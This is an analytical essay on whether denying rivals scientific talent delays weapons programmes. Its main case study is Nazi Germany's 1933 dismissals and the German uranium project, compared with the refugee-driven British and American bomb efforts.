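# Can controlling access to scientific talent stop rivals from building dangerous technologies?

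## What controlling scientific talent means and how its effect is judged

Talent control is any state measure that decides where scientists and engineers may study, work or travel. Governments have practised it for reasons including racial policy, immigration politics and fear of spies. Talent denial is talent control meant to deprive a rival of skilled people or their knowledge. States have tried it, or done it unintentionally, in contests over nuclear weapons, missiles, advanced chips and, most recently, artificial intelligence.

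Whether talent denial works depends on whether success means preventing a rival from ever building the technology or making the rival build it later than it otherwise would have. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis (2013) concluded that a lack of hands-on experience probably will not stop an illicit weapons programme. He called it a "show slower" because it makes early failures more likely, raises the cost and delays completion. Delay can still be valuable because it gives diplomacy and sanctions more time to work. A two-year delay can also become prevention if a war ends or the government falls in that time, although the delay is then only partly responsible.

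### The levers

States have six main ways of controlling where talent goes:

- Dismissing or expelling people. Germany's law of 7 April 1933 removed Jews and the "politically unreliable" from the civil service, university scientists among them, as *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, a summary of research by the economist Fabian Waldinger, recounts.
- Admitting people. A state offers visas and posts to specialists whom a rival has lost or would like to keep.
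- Refusing entry or training. The narrowest form is a study ban, which bars nationals of a given country from training in listed subjects.
- Forbidding exit. An exit control stops a state's own specialists from leaving without permission; in September 2026 China imposed exit bans on people it deems a danger to its industrial or technological security, The New Indian Express reported in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).
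- Paying people to stay. After the Soviet collapse the United States gave grants to senior Russian weapons scientists to keep them from selling their expertise, a programme that Carrigan (2007) describes in *Learning to build the bomb*.
- Killing people. Dennis mentions reported attempts to target Iran's top nuclear scientists.

### What a programme needs

Dennis lists what a country needs, besides the will, to make a nuclear weapon: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, computing power, processing plants, money, a site, and institutions that can run a very large construction project. He calls the list incomplete and adds experience to it. More generally, a programme to build a bomb, a missile or a chip factory needs people, written knowledge, tacit knowledge, materials, equipment, money and a decision to proceed. The most important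 material for a bomb is fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium, because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without it.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and personal contact and find hard to write down. The idea comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who said that "we can know more than we can tell". MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, locate it in people rather than in texts, equations and drawings. A spy can copy a blueprint, but to get the skill of the person who built from it, a state has to bring that person over, send someone to learn from them, or work it out again by trial and error. Controlling people could therefore matter even when the documents are public, and the record of weapons programmes somewhat supports this.

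But what counts as tacit changes over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. In its early years, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. Laboratories now buy a machine to do this. A state that controls the people with the skill has the most control over a technology while it is young, and less as manufacturers build the skill into equipment that anyone with money can order.

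### The critical path

Some tasks in a programme can run side by side, while others must wait for earlier tasks to finish. The critical path is the slowest chain of necessary tasks, and it sets the earliest date at which the programme can finish. Every other chain has slack, meaning it can slip by some amount without moving that date. In *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009) used critical-path analysis, a standard project management tool, to study how an outsider could delay a bomb programme as much as possible.

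Losing scientists may not delay a weapons programme if another part of the work takes longer than theirs. Suppose a state has thirty bomb designers who need 24 months to finish a design, and plants that need 60 months to make enough fissile material. The two jobs run in parallel and a weapon requires both, so the programme finishes in month 60 and the designers have 36 months of slack. If ten designers leave at the start, the remaining twenty need 36 months to do the 720 person-months of design work (30 × 24), assuming it divides evenly. The programme still finishes in month 60, despite losing a third of its designers.

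If the material takes only 12 months, the design work determines when the programme finishes, and the same ten departures delay it by a year, from month 24 to month 36. With *n* designers and *M* months for the material, the programme takes 720/*n* or *M* months, whichever is longer. If *M* is 60, losing designers delays the programme only when fewer than twelve remain.

The example separates designers from material more sharply than real programmes do. Enriching uranium takes chemists and engineers, and if they leave, that work will take longer than 60 months. One can therefore learn little from the number of scientists lost without knowing which jobs they did. Disrupting a task that has slack can also delay the project if the disruption lasts long enough. In an illustration by Brown and colleagues, a six-week disruption to a task with two weeks of slack delays the whole project by four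 weeks, while a disruption to any single task on the critical path delays it by two weeks, because those tasks recover faster.

Brown and colleagues also assume that the rival sees the interference and changes its plans. It can spend more on the slow tasks or switch to another method of enrichment. Estimates that ignore such reactions will usually overstate the delay.

Nobody knows a project's critical path, the sequence of tasks that determines how long it takes, in advance. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in a popular account of their work for The Independent, describe how physicists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, at first thought the hard part would be producing the fissile material. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the design laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several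 thousand staff. An outsider guessing at a rival's critical path, usually in secret and from scraps of information, is unlikely to do better than Wigner did from inside the project.

### Why the work does not divide evenly

The step from 24 months to 36 was based on the assumption that two-thirds of the people do the work at two-thirds of the speed. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic on managing software projects, explains that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can split a task and need not talk to each other, as in picking cotton. Some tasks have to happen in sequence, and adding people does not shorten them (his example is pregnancy). By the same logic, removing people may not lengthen them much.

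A smaller team also needs less coordination. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of *n* has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 435 for thirty designers and 190 for twenty. The smaller team spends less of its time on meetings, so losing a third of the staff might reduce output by less than a third.

Replacing the lost people takes longer than it seems, because experienced staff have to stop their own work to train the newcomers. Brooks describes a project where three programmers have fallen a month behind and the manager adds two more. If training takes a month and occupies one of the original three, the team has used three person-months on unplanned work, and the product is as late as it would have been if no one had joined.

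The biggest distortion comes from treating designers as identical, because who leaves can matter more than how many. Brooks cites measurements of experienced programmers in which the best were about ten times as productive as the worst. Suppose three of the thirty designers in the example are each worth ten of the others. If ten ordinary designers leave, the job takes about 29 months instead of 24. If the ten include those three, it takes about 68 months, which is longer than the 60 needed for the material, so a loss that had seemed harmless now delays the programme. This example exaggerates the effect, since the measured ratio compares the best with the worst in one group of programmers, and real gaps from the average will be smaller.

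There is good evidence that losing a leading scientist also harms the work of those who remain. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent academics who died early and unexpectedly, which made the losses close to random. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by 5 to 8 percent on average and did not recover. This effect is fairly small per colleague, and it was measured in published papers rather than delays to a weapons program.

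### Losing the people who make the case

Losing scientists can slow a project. It may also prevent the project from starting, if nobody is left to show the government that it is feasible.

By Dennis's account, the American decision to pursue an atomic bomb took a lot of persuading. When news of nuclear fission reached the United States, the armed services showed little interest in a weapon, and President Roosevelt's Uranium Committee accomplished little. The science administrator Vannevar Bush then had three successive committees of the National Academy of Sciences study the question. He went back to the president only after the third stated that a bomb was possible in a reasonable time, with a limited amount of uranium-235. Roosevelt gave initial approval in October 1941. In Britain, a short memorandum by two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had already made a similar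 case.

Losing the people who can prove that a technology is feasible differs from losing its designers. A handful of people can supply that proof, so a handful of departures can remove it and delay the start of the work. But this effect lasts only while feasibility is in doubt. As Dennis points out, anyone who sets out to build a nuclear weapon today knows that it can be done. Once a government knows this, denying it talent can only slow the work.

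### The balance

Delay to the rival is only part of what talent control brings about. The cases need a fuller account, which has four terms:

*delay to the rival + gain to the receiving state − what leaks to the rival − what the controlling state loses*

The effect is judged from the point of view of the state or alliance that wants to hold the rival back. An engineer who leaves the rival to join that side counts twice in its favour, as a delay to the rival and a gain for itself, while an engineer it expels who then works for the rival counts twice against it. Killing an engineer brings no state a gain in talent. The terms have no common unit (they include months, skills, secrets and money), so the formula will not produce a number. It is meant to prevent anyone from reporting the delay and leaving out the other terms.

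A country can gain a lot from scientists and engineers born abroad. The US National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) cites an estimate that half of the American defence industry's workers with advanced science and engineering degrees were born abroad, against 34 percent of such workers elsewhere in the economy. In a small field, a few people moving is enough to make a difference. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025), a history of computer weather forecasting, gives two examples of talent deciding where the field developed. The graduate students of the Japanese meteorologist Shigekata Syono emigrated to the United States, and Carl-Gustaf Rossby moved from the United States to Sweden.

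The standard objection to admitting foreign scientists is that knowledge will leak to rivals. The National Academies cite a private intelligence firm's finding that China recruited at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021. Dollar figures for leakage deserve more suspicion. Official American training material for researchers has put the annual loss at nearly $600 billion, but the National Academies traced that number to an estimate of counterfeit goods, pirated software and stolen trade secrets across the entire economy, so it doesn't measure what foreign scientists take from universities.

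Restrictions on talent can also hurt the country that imposes them. The National Academies collected evidence of this from H-1B visas, the main American permit for skilled foreign workers. In cities where companies were refused more visas, computer-related jobs for US citizens declined in the following years. In a survey of more than 500 human resources professionals, 86 percent of the companies had hired abroad for jobs they had meant to fill in the United States, because of uncertainty over visas. These studies measure jobs and wages, so they are at most indirect evidence of how much a restriction harms a weapons programme.

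### The trouble with counterfactuals

A delay is the time between when the rival would have finished with its people in place and when it actually finished. Archives record only the actual date. The other date is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. With thousands of cases, a statistician could compare programmes that lost scientists with programmes that did not, but there are perhaps a dozen, and they differ from one another in more ways than there are cases. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that anyone who makes a causal claim in this situation has to rely on counterfactuals and should state them openly.

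His test for a good counterfactual is "cotenability", a term he took from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. It means that everything else that mattered to the outcome could have stayed the same if one factor had been different. The claim that Germany would have built an atomic bomb had it kept its Jewish physicists probably fails this test. To keep them, Germany would have needed a government that did not pass the law of April 1933, and so in all likelihood one that was not National Socialist. That government might not have started a war or wanted a bomb. The United States might not have wanted one as badly either, since, as Dennis notes, it decided to build one on the assumption that Nazi Germany would do the same. The politics that drove the scientists out also shaped the programme they would have worked on, so we cannot assume away the expulsions and keep everything else the same.

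Under Fearon's argument, it is not enough to object that Hitler's government could never have kept these people. A critic also has to identify what else would have changed and explain how that would have altered the result. Fearon expected small causes, such as a single deportation order, to pass this test more easily than big ones, such as a dictatorship's racial policy, because records often show leaders weighing several options, and one can imagine a different choice without changing much else about the period.

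A scenario that depends on many suppositions is unlikely to be right, even when each one is plausible. If it needs five things to happen, each with even odds given the ones before, it has about a 3 percent chance. The claim that people mattered more than materials requires at least two such scenarios, one in which the programme keeps its scientists but lacks the uranium, and one in which it has the uranium but lacks the scientists.

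## Germany's dismissal of Jewish scientists and its uranium project

Nazi Germany's dismissal of Jewish scientists is the best-known case of a state driving away its own talent, and many people believe it is why Hitler never had an atomic bomb. The German government, not a rival, removed them from its universities on racial and political grounds, more than five years before anyone discovered nuclear fission.

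The civil service law of 7 April 1933 applied to university professors because they were state officials. Section 3 required officials "of non-Aryan descent" to retire, and section 4 let the government dismiss people whose political past it distrusted (German History in Documents and Images, *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service (April 7, 1933)*). A regulation issued four days later classified anyone with one Jewish grandparent as non-Aryan (Jewish Virtual Library, *Regulation Concerning the Requirement that Civil Servants Be Aryans*). President Hindenburg insisted on exempting those who had held their posts since August 1914, had fought at the front, or had lost a father or son in the war. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, in *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service*, dates the end of these exemptions to after his death in August 1934, while Fabian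 Waldinger attributes it to the citizenship laws of 1935. The government extended the dismissals to Austria after annexing it in 1938.

More than 1,000 academics lost their posts at German universities. Waldinger calculated in *Bombs, Brains, and Science* that about 15 percent of physicists, 14 percent of chemists and nearly 19 percent of mathematicians at German and Austrian universities were dismissed between 1933 and 1940, most of them in 1933. Eleven of the dismissed scientists were current or future Nobel laureates, including Albert Einstein, Max Born and Erwin Schrödinger. Most emigrated, and the majority found positions at foreign universities.

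Judging by citations, the physicists who left were far better than average. They made up 15 percent of the profession, but their papers had drawn 64 percent of its citations, about ten times as many per head as those of the physicists who stayed. The gap was much smaller in chemistry, where the dismissed chemists had 23 percent of the citations, a little under twice as many per head as their colleagues. This smaller gap matters for the bomb because purifying uranium and extracting plutonium are largely work for chemists and engineers.

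Some estimates are higher. In *Hitler's Brain Drain?*, a review of Gordon Fraser's book *The Quantum Exodus*, Chapman (2013) writes that a quarter of Germany's physicists left practically overnight. Waldinger's lists cover only people with the right to lecture at a university, so students and assistants may account for some of the difference.

### What the dismissals did to German research

Waldinger wanted to know whether research depends more on scientists or on their laboratories. This is usually hard to tell, since good scientists attract money for laboratories and good laboratories attract scientists. Waldinger used two shocks that hit German departments very unevenly. Some departments lost more than 60 percent of their staff to the dismissals, and others lost nobody. Heidelberg lost 60 percent of its mathematicians, almost 10 percent of its chemists and no physicists. Allied bombs then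 destroyed some departments' buildings and missed others, largely by chance. No Allied directive listed universities as targets, and in 1941 only about a fifth of British bombers got within five miles of their targets.

He compiled staff lists for physics, chemistry and mathematics at 35 universities, 105 departments in all, at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. For each of the 5,716 scientists he counted papers in leading journals over a five-year window around each date, then added these up by department and put the three subjects on a common scale. The figures for bomb damage came from university archives, where departments had filed detailed reports in order to get money for rebuilding. He then estimated an equation of this form:

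*output*(*d*, *t*) = *β*(*t*) × *dismissals*(*d*) + *γ*(*t*) × *destruction*(*d*) + *department*(*d*) + *year*(*t*) + *error*

Here *d* is a department and *t* a year. The department term accounts for lasting differences between departments, and the year term accounts for whatever affected all of them at once. *β*(*t*) then measures how far departments that lost scientists had fallen behind the rest by year *t*, and *γ*(*t*) does the same for departments whose buildings were bombed.

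*Bombs, Brains, and Science*, in the version Waldinger published in 2016, estimates that losing 10 percent of a department's scientists, or about one person in an average department, reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much departments typically differ. This effect was still present in 1980. Losing 10 percent of the buildings to bombing reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and bombed departments had caught up by 1961. Some estimates put them slightly ahead by 1970, perhaps because they had rebuilt with better equipment.

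Losing a scientist in the top 5 percent lowered a department's output by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations in the long run, according to the 2012 version. Waldinger attributes this mainly to hiring. Eminent scientists attract other good ones, and departments that had lost theirs appointed weaker scientists for decades.

He put the total loss to the affected departments at 9,576 papers in leading journals by 1980, a third of their output and about nine times the loss from bombing. This may overstate the damage to Germany as a whole, because the method compares German departments with one another. If a promising physicist avoided Göttingen because Born had gone and took a post at an unaffected German university instead, the gap between the two would widen even though Germany had lost nobody. The evidence that losing scientists did more harm than losing buildings is also weaker than it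 looks. In 1950 the difference between the two effects was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.097), and the departments that were later bombed had been gaining on the others during the 1930s, which makes the bombing estimate less reliable.

Still, the central finding that the dismissals did lasting harm to German science is convincing, but it does not show that they kept Germany from building a weapon. The war lasted six years, so it makes little difference that the harm lasted fifty, and laboratories that recovered by 1961 did so too late to help. The departments in the study also needed little more than a building and some apparatus, whereas a bomb programme needs factories.

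Published papers may even be a sign that scientists are not working on a weapon. American physicists stopped publishing on fission in mid-1940. In Germany, some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays appeared during the war. Rudolf Peierls, who read German journals for the British in the early years of the war, concluded that Germany had no crash programme. If Germany had put its best physicists to work on a bomb, its output on Waldinger's measure would have fallen.

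### The case for blaming the expulsions

In *How the Jews Defeated Hitler*, the political scientist Benjamin Ginsberg makes the popular claim that Germany "might have come into the possession of the atom bomb" had it not driven its best scientists into exile (the passage appears in The Counterfactual History Review's *What If the Jews Really Defeated Hitler?*). Fraser argues much the same in *The Quantum Exodus*, and adds that the Holocaust used up resources that a bomb would have needed. Chapman found the argument about talent persuasive and the one about resources much less so. He also points out that Fraser concedes near the end of the book that a stripped-down German project might have been feasible if it had been given priority, which would mean that the exiles were not essential.

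Germany began work on uranium early. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and by September 1939 the army's weapons office, Army Ordnance, was running a research project with many of the country's leading nuclear physicists. The project's members became known as the Uranium Club, and Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, was their intellectual leader.

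Germany's uranium project stayed small. According to *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023), it had fewer than a hundred staff, spread over 22 institutes in 12 cities, and no graduate engineers. Heisenberg's reactor group in Leipzig consisted of Robert Döpel, a physicist; his wife, a lawyer; and a technician. In *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) calls the project a research programme rather than a production programme.

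*How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to work out whether Germany's uranium project could have gone further than it did. It uses the actual costs, workforce and timetable of the Manhattan Project to assess which parts of that project wartime Germany could have copied.

### The Manhattan Project as a yardstick

The Manhattan Project cost about 2 billion dollars, and Germany's V-2 rocket programme cost about 2 billion marks. A mark was worth 40 American cents, but the German economy was less than half the size of the American one, so the two programmes took about the same share of their countries' economies. Germany could therefore afford one project on this scale, and it chose rockets. Its uranium project cost about 10 million marks, half a percent of the cost of the V-2.

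The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944. Because turnover was high, some 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945, about one in every 250 Americans. Popp and colleagues put the upper limit for Germany at 60,000, the number of concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers in the V-2 programme. A third of those prisoners and labourers died.

| | Manhattan Project | German uranium project |
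|---|---|---|
| Total cost | about $2 billion | about 10 million marks |
| Staff | about 125,000 at the peak | fewer than 100 |
| Uranium metal | 100,000 kg in a single reactor | at most 13,700 kg made during the war |
| Heavy water | about 30,000 kg made by the end of 1945, including Canada | about 1,400 kg in Heisenberg's last experiment |

One of the two routes to a bomb was to enrich uranium, which means separating out uranium-235, an isotope that makes up only 0.7 percent of the natural metal. The isotopes are chemically identical and differ in mass by little more than 1 percent, so a plant has to repeat the separation many times. The American enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about 1.2 billion dollars, and by mid-August 1945 they had made enough enriched uranium for one bomb.

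Popp and colleagues conclude that this was entirely out of Germany's reach. Their argument from cost is weaker than they suggest, because they say Oak Ridge cost three times as much as the V-2, but at the exchange rate they give, it cost only one and a half times as much. The demand for electricity would not have ruled it out either. At its height, Oak Ridge used close to 1 percent of American power, which would have been about 3 percent of Germany's.

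The technical and military obstacles were more serious, and additional theoretical physicists would have done little to overcome them. The chemist Paul Harteck and his colleagues tried separating the isotopes by heat but gave up in the autumn of 1941, because the method hardly worked on the only practical uranium gas. They turned to centrifuges, but shortages and air raids delayed the work. Jesse Beams, the American physicist whose design they had adopted, reviewed their work after the war and judged that in 1945 they were still far behind where the Americans had been at the end of 1943. A German plant on the scale of Oak Ridge would also have been a huge target for Allied bombers.

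The other route was plutonium, which forms in a reactor running on ordinary uranium and can then be extracted chemically. The plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, cost about 390 million dollars, half as much as the V-2 programme. German physicists learned of this route in the summer of 1940 from an American journal article. To affect the war, Germany would have needed several bombs by about the time of the Normandy landings in June 1944, four years later. The Americans spent about three years on research in universities and industry, then took another three years from the formal start of their project in August 1942 to make their first four bombs.

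It is barely conceivable that Germany could have built a few plutonium bombs if it had started a large, well-run programme by about mid-1940 and met no serious delays. The programme would also have had to handle intensely radioactive fuel, probably in underground caverns, because a bombed extraction plant would have poisoned the region around it. Popp and colleagues call success very unlikely, though not impossible.

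### What the project lacked

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons down. The Americans used graphite, while German Army Ordnance decided on heavy water in May 1940. The historian Mark Walker, in *Nazis and the Bomb*, says the army chose heavy water because a plant in occupied Norway could supply it cheaply. He rejects the explanation historians long gave, that the physicist Walther Bothe had wrongly measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs. That explanation would support the lost-talent argument, since a stronger physics community might have caught the mistake. Popp and colleagues hold that Bothe's measurement was correct for German graphite, which was less pure than American graphite. The question is still open. Popp and de Klerk had earlier, in 2023, called the choice of heavy water scientifically weak and blamed it for a two-year delay.

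Heavy water was then always in short supply. The Norwegian plant at first produced 10 kg a month. The first American heavy-water reactor held about 6,300 kg of it and was still too weak to be much use for making plutonium. The plant would have needed over fifty years to produce that much at its original rate, and about three years at the 180 kg a month that Harteck's improved process eventually reached.

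Germany's uranium shortage was partly self-inflicted. After invading Belgium, Germany shipped home 370 tonnes of uranium oxide but gave none of it to the research project. In the spring of 1940, Harteck borrowed 15 tonnes of dry ice from the chemical industry to use as a moderator and asked for all the uranium available. Heisenberg and the army's project manager, Kurt Diebner, sent him 185 kg, and the experiment failed. Popp and de Klerk cite a recent calculation that 12 to 20 tonnes of oxide would have been enough for a chain reaction.

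Germany also lacked a working cyclotron, the particle accelerator that physicists needed to make and study the first traces of plutonium. In 1939 the world had fourteen cyclotrons, nine of them American. Bothe spent six years building one in Heidelberg and finished it in the autumn of 1944 without army support. The university there had lost no physicists to the dismissals.

Germany had the skill to run cyclotrons. Wolfgang Gentner had learned to work with them at Berkeley and got the captured one in Paris running, but he had agreed with its French owner to keep it out of military use. According to Popp and de Klerk, a technician made sure the machine was always broken when someone from the Uranium Club wanted it. Heisenberg blocked a plan to take the Copenhagen cyclotron to Germany. In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, offered to build cyclotrons as large as the American ones,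 but Heisenberg declined, saying that Germany lacked the experience.

Popp and colleagues consider the most important gap to be that Germany had nothing like the memorandum Frisch and Peierls wrote in Britain, which set out how a bomb would work. Heisenberg gave the bomb half a page in a 42-page report on reactors, and what he described was really an exploding reactor. Army Ordnance reviewed the whole project in February 1942, drawing on about 140 secret reports, and had no work to show on plutonium or the physics of a bomb. Without a feasibility study, officials had no basis for committing billions.

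The expulsions are most likely to have mattered here, since it took only two people to make the case in Britain. Both had trained under many of the same teachers as the members of the Uranium Club. Popp and colleagues believe that the physicists who remained in Germany were fully capable of writing such a paper. Some came close to the subject. Heisenberg's colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker filed a patent application in 1941 for making plutonium in a reactor, and Fritz Houtermans, who was outside the Uranium Club, outlined a reactor for the same purpose that August. But nobody was told to do the calculation or did it unprompted. Somebody might have if there had been more first-rate theorists in the country, though how much more likely that would have been is guesswork.

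### Whether the scientists tried

Walker also plays down the loss of talent. He writes that Germany did not lack scientists, resources or will, and that its leaders "did not really try". In his account, the army decided how far to take the project in the winter of 1941–42. Until then Germany had been winning quickly and needed no wonder weapons. After the Soviet counterattack and the American entry into the war, Army Ordnance asked its scientists for the first time when it could expect a nuclear weapon. They answered that a bomb was possible in principle but would take enormous resources and would not come soon. The army reasonably kept the work at laboratory scale.

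Popp and colleagues agree that the state never committed itself, but they object to the claim in Walker's 2024 book that the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Yet Walker had written in *Nazis and the Bomb* that Heisenberg and his colleagues "did not push as hard as they could have", so the two sides are closer on this point than their dispute suggests.

They differ more over motive. In 2023 Popp and de Klerk argued that the scientists held back on purpose to avoid arousing political interest in a bomb. The blocked cyclotrons fit this reading. But some of the scientists also told this story about themselves after the war at Farm Hall, the English country house where the British interned ten of them and secretly recorded their conversations. Walker describes in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* how the story took shape there. After the news of Hiroshima, von Weizsäcker said that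 the physicists had not wanted to succeed, "on principle". Hahn did not believe him, and Erich Bagge, a younger physicist, called the claim absurd. Heisenberg gave a more practical reason, saying that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the courage to tell the government to employ 120,000 men. The 2026 paper is more cautious about motive than its predecessor and concludes that "we will never know".

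Scholars also disagree about how much the Germans understood. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, disputes Walker's claim that in the summer of 1942 nobody in Britain or America understood bomb physics comprehensively either. Reed points out that Allied reports had by then covered the amount of material needed, the likely yield and the practical engineering. The Farm Hall recordings support Reed, since Heisenberg's first attempt there to calculate the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will explode, was badly wrong.

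### Separating the causes

Reed's review also attributes the German failure to poor coordination, low priority, limited resources, infighting, Allied operations and the worsening war, but does not list the expulsions. The state of reactor research in mid-1942 helps to explain why. Physicists in Leipzig and Chicago first achieved positive neutron growth within a few months of each other. Germany had reached this point nine years after the dismissals, with the scientists who remained. By December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had a self-sustaining reactor, with more than 350 tonnes of graphite and over 40 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide. Heisenberg and Döpel had worked with 570 kg of uranium in Leipzig. The Germans fell behind because they had no equivalent of the industry the Americans had built to supply Fermi.

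If Germany's only real chance of building a bomb was to start in 1940, the army's decisions and Germany's early victories mattered most. General Karl Becker, the head of Army Ordnance and a trained chemist, killed himself in April 1940. His successor, Emil Leeb, had no ties to science, and the army did not change course when the plutonium route became known that summer. By then Germany had defeated France and saw no need for a new kind of weapon. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, an order came to drop research that would not produce results in time, and Army Ordnance handed the project to a civilian research council.

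Air raids and shortages kept Germany from making up the lost time, but they did most of their damage after it had already missed the date by which it had to start. The expected strain on the economy mattered earlier because it made the scientists' 1942 estimate so discouraging.

The army acted as though it had enough physicists. In January 1940 it took over half of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, whose Dutch director, Peter Debye, had to leave because he would not become a German citizen. In 1941 it drafted ten of the institute's younger employees, including almost all the doctoral students working on uranium. Popp and de Klerk accept that the dismissals of 1933 weakened German physics intellectually, but they warn against overstating this, because the uranium project never required more than the remaining scientists could do.

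The refugee physicist Eugene Wigner warned that Germany might have six plutonium bombs before the end of 1942. He and the other refugees knew very little about the German programme and were badly wrong about it. But they knew their former colleagues, and knew better than anyone which physicists Germany had lost, and they still thought those who remained could build a bomb.

The loss of people might have badly hampered a serious German programme. Los Alamos employed some 2,500 people at its peak, and Germany would have had to find a comparable staff from a smaller and weaker pool. But Germany never started such a programme, so the dismissals could not have delayed its completion.

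### If Germany had kept them

Ginsberg concedes that if the Germans had not been "blinded by Nazism" they might never have started the war, so the claim that they would have had the bomb fails Fearon's test.

A smaller change to history makes a better counterfactual. The 1933 law already exempted veterans, and it let the interior minister make further exceptions for officials who were abroad. Suppose the government had also exempted physicists who might be useful to the army, and had never withdrawn the exemption. One of them would still have had to write a feasibility study by the summer of 1940, and Leeb would have had to act on it just after the victory over France. Germany would then have had to build the reactors and extraction plants in less than four years.

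The Nazi government also probably would not have trusted Jewish scientists if it had kept them. Heisenberg was not Jewish, but the SS still investigated him for a year and questioned him at its Berlin headquarters. Campaigners for "Aryan physics" attacked relativity as Jewish.

Frisch and Peierls would have had little reason to help Germany, either. Popp and colleagues attribute the British memorandum to scientific curiosity, though they wonder whether the two physicists also wanted to be useful to the country that had taken them in. Wellerstein writes that they were "worried sick" about a Nazi bomb. If fear of Hitler or gratitude to Britain moved them, they would probably not have written the memorandum for Germany.

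## Refugee scientists in the British and American bomb programmes

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls reached Birmingham after years of short-term posts, as Reed recounts in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025). Frisch, an Austrian, worked in Hamburg until 1933, when his professor found him a place in London on a one-year grant from a fund for displaced academics. When the grant ended, he went to Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. In the summer of 1939 Mark Oliphant, the head of physics at Birmingham, offered him a lectureship. Oliphant had already recruited Peierls, a theorist from Berlin who had done his doctorate under Heisenberg.

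After war broke out, the British authorities classed both men as enemy aliens. They let the two work on nuclear physics because they thought it less sensitive than radar, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021).

### The memorandum

Before 1940, most physicists who thought about a uranium bomb assumed that it would need tons of material. Bohr had predicted that only the rare isotope uranium-235 would fission easily. Around February 1940, Frisch asked Peierls what would happen if someone had a large lump of pure uranium-235. Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass a few months earlier but had not put numbers into it. The two men now did, using rough estimates, and got about 600 grams.

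The correct critical mass is about 46 kilograms. They had overestimated how readily uranium-235 fissions, and James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, noticed that their value was much higher than an American measurement. The mistake may have helped their case. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) call the critical size the only uncertainty and admit that a much larger one would make the bomb harder to build. But they were right that the amount needed was a matter of kilograms, which meant an aircraft could carry a bomb and a country might be able to separate enough uranium-235 to make one.

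The memorandum had a technical part and a non-technical part for officials. The second part compared the explosion to 1,000 tons of dynamite and warned that fallout would kill many civilians, which might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use. It also argued that Germany might already be building one, since all the theoretical data had been published, and that the best reply would be to threaten Germany with the same weapon.

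Oliphant sent the paper to Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's committee on the science of air warfare. Tizard told the War Cabinet that anything of real military significance was very unlikely to come of it (Lee, 2022, *Crucial?*). He still had the physicist George Thomson set up a group to investigate, which became known as the MAUD Committee. Frisch and Peierls, the government's two leading experts, could not join the committee examining their own idea because they were refugees. Thomson involved them anyway by making them consultants.

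The committee commissioned research at four universities and Imperial Chemical Industries. According to Fakley's *The British Mission*, this work had shown by the end of 1940 that industry could separate uranium-235, and nothing had contradicted the prediction that a bomb was possible. In July 1941 the committee reported that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, which could be ready in roughly two years. That summer Churchill became the first national leader to approve a bomb project.

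### How the findings reached Washington

American scientists heard about this work early but did little in response. In the autumn of 1940 Tizard led a mission to Washington to share British military science, and John Cockcroft, a member of the MAUD Committee, described the committee's findings to American colleagues. Yet the first of Bush's National Academy of Sciences committees reported in May 1941 that a bomb was unlikely before 1945. It discussed a bomb only in terms of slow neutrons, although a slow reaction would blow the uranium apart before doing much damage. The second committee, in July, could promise no immediate applications.

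Days later, Bush received a draft of the MAUD report from the American liaison office in London, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history (Gosling, 2010). The Nuclear Museum recounts that Lyman Briggs, the head of the American Uranium Committee, put other copies in his safe without showing them to the committee's members. Oliphant flew to the United States in August, officially to discuss radar. He told the committee what the British had found, then went to Berkeley in September and won over Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron.

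If Bush had the draft in July, Oliphant's visit, often credited with alerting the Americans, probably mattered more for winning allies who would press for action than for the information he brought. James Conant, Bush's deputy on scientific matters, was one of those who changed their minds. In September 1941, Conant said he had argued for shelving work on uranium until the war was over, but now had before him plans for "a definite, highly effective weapon" (quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward*, 2014).

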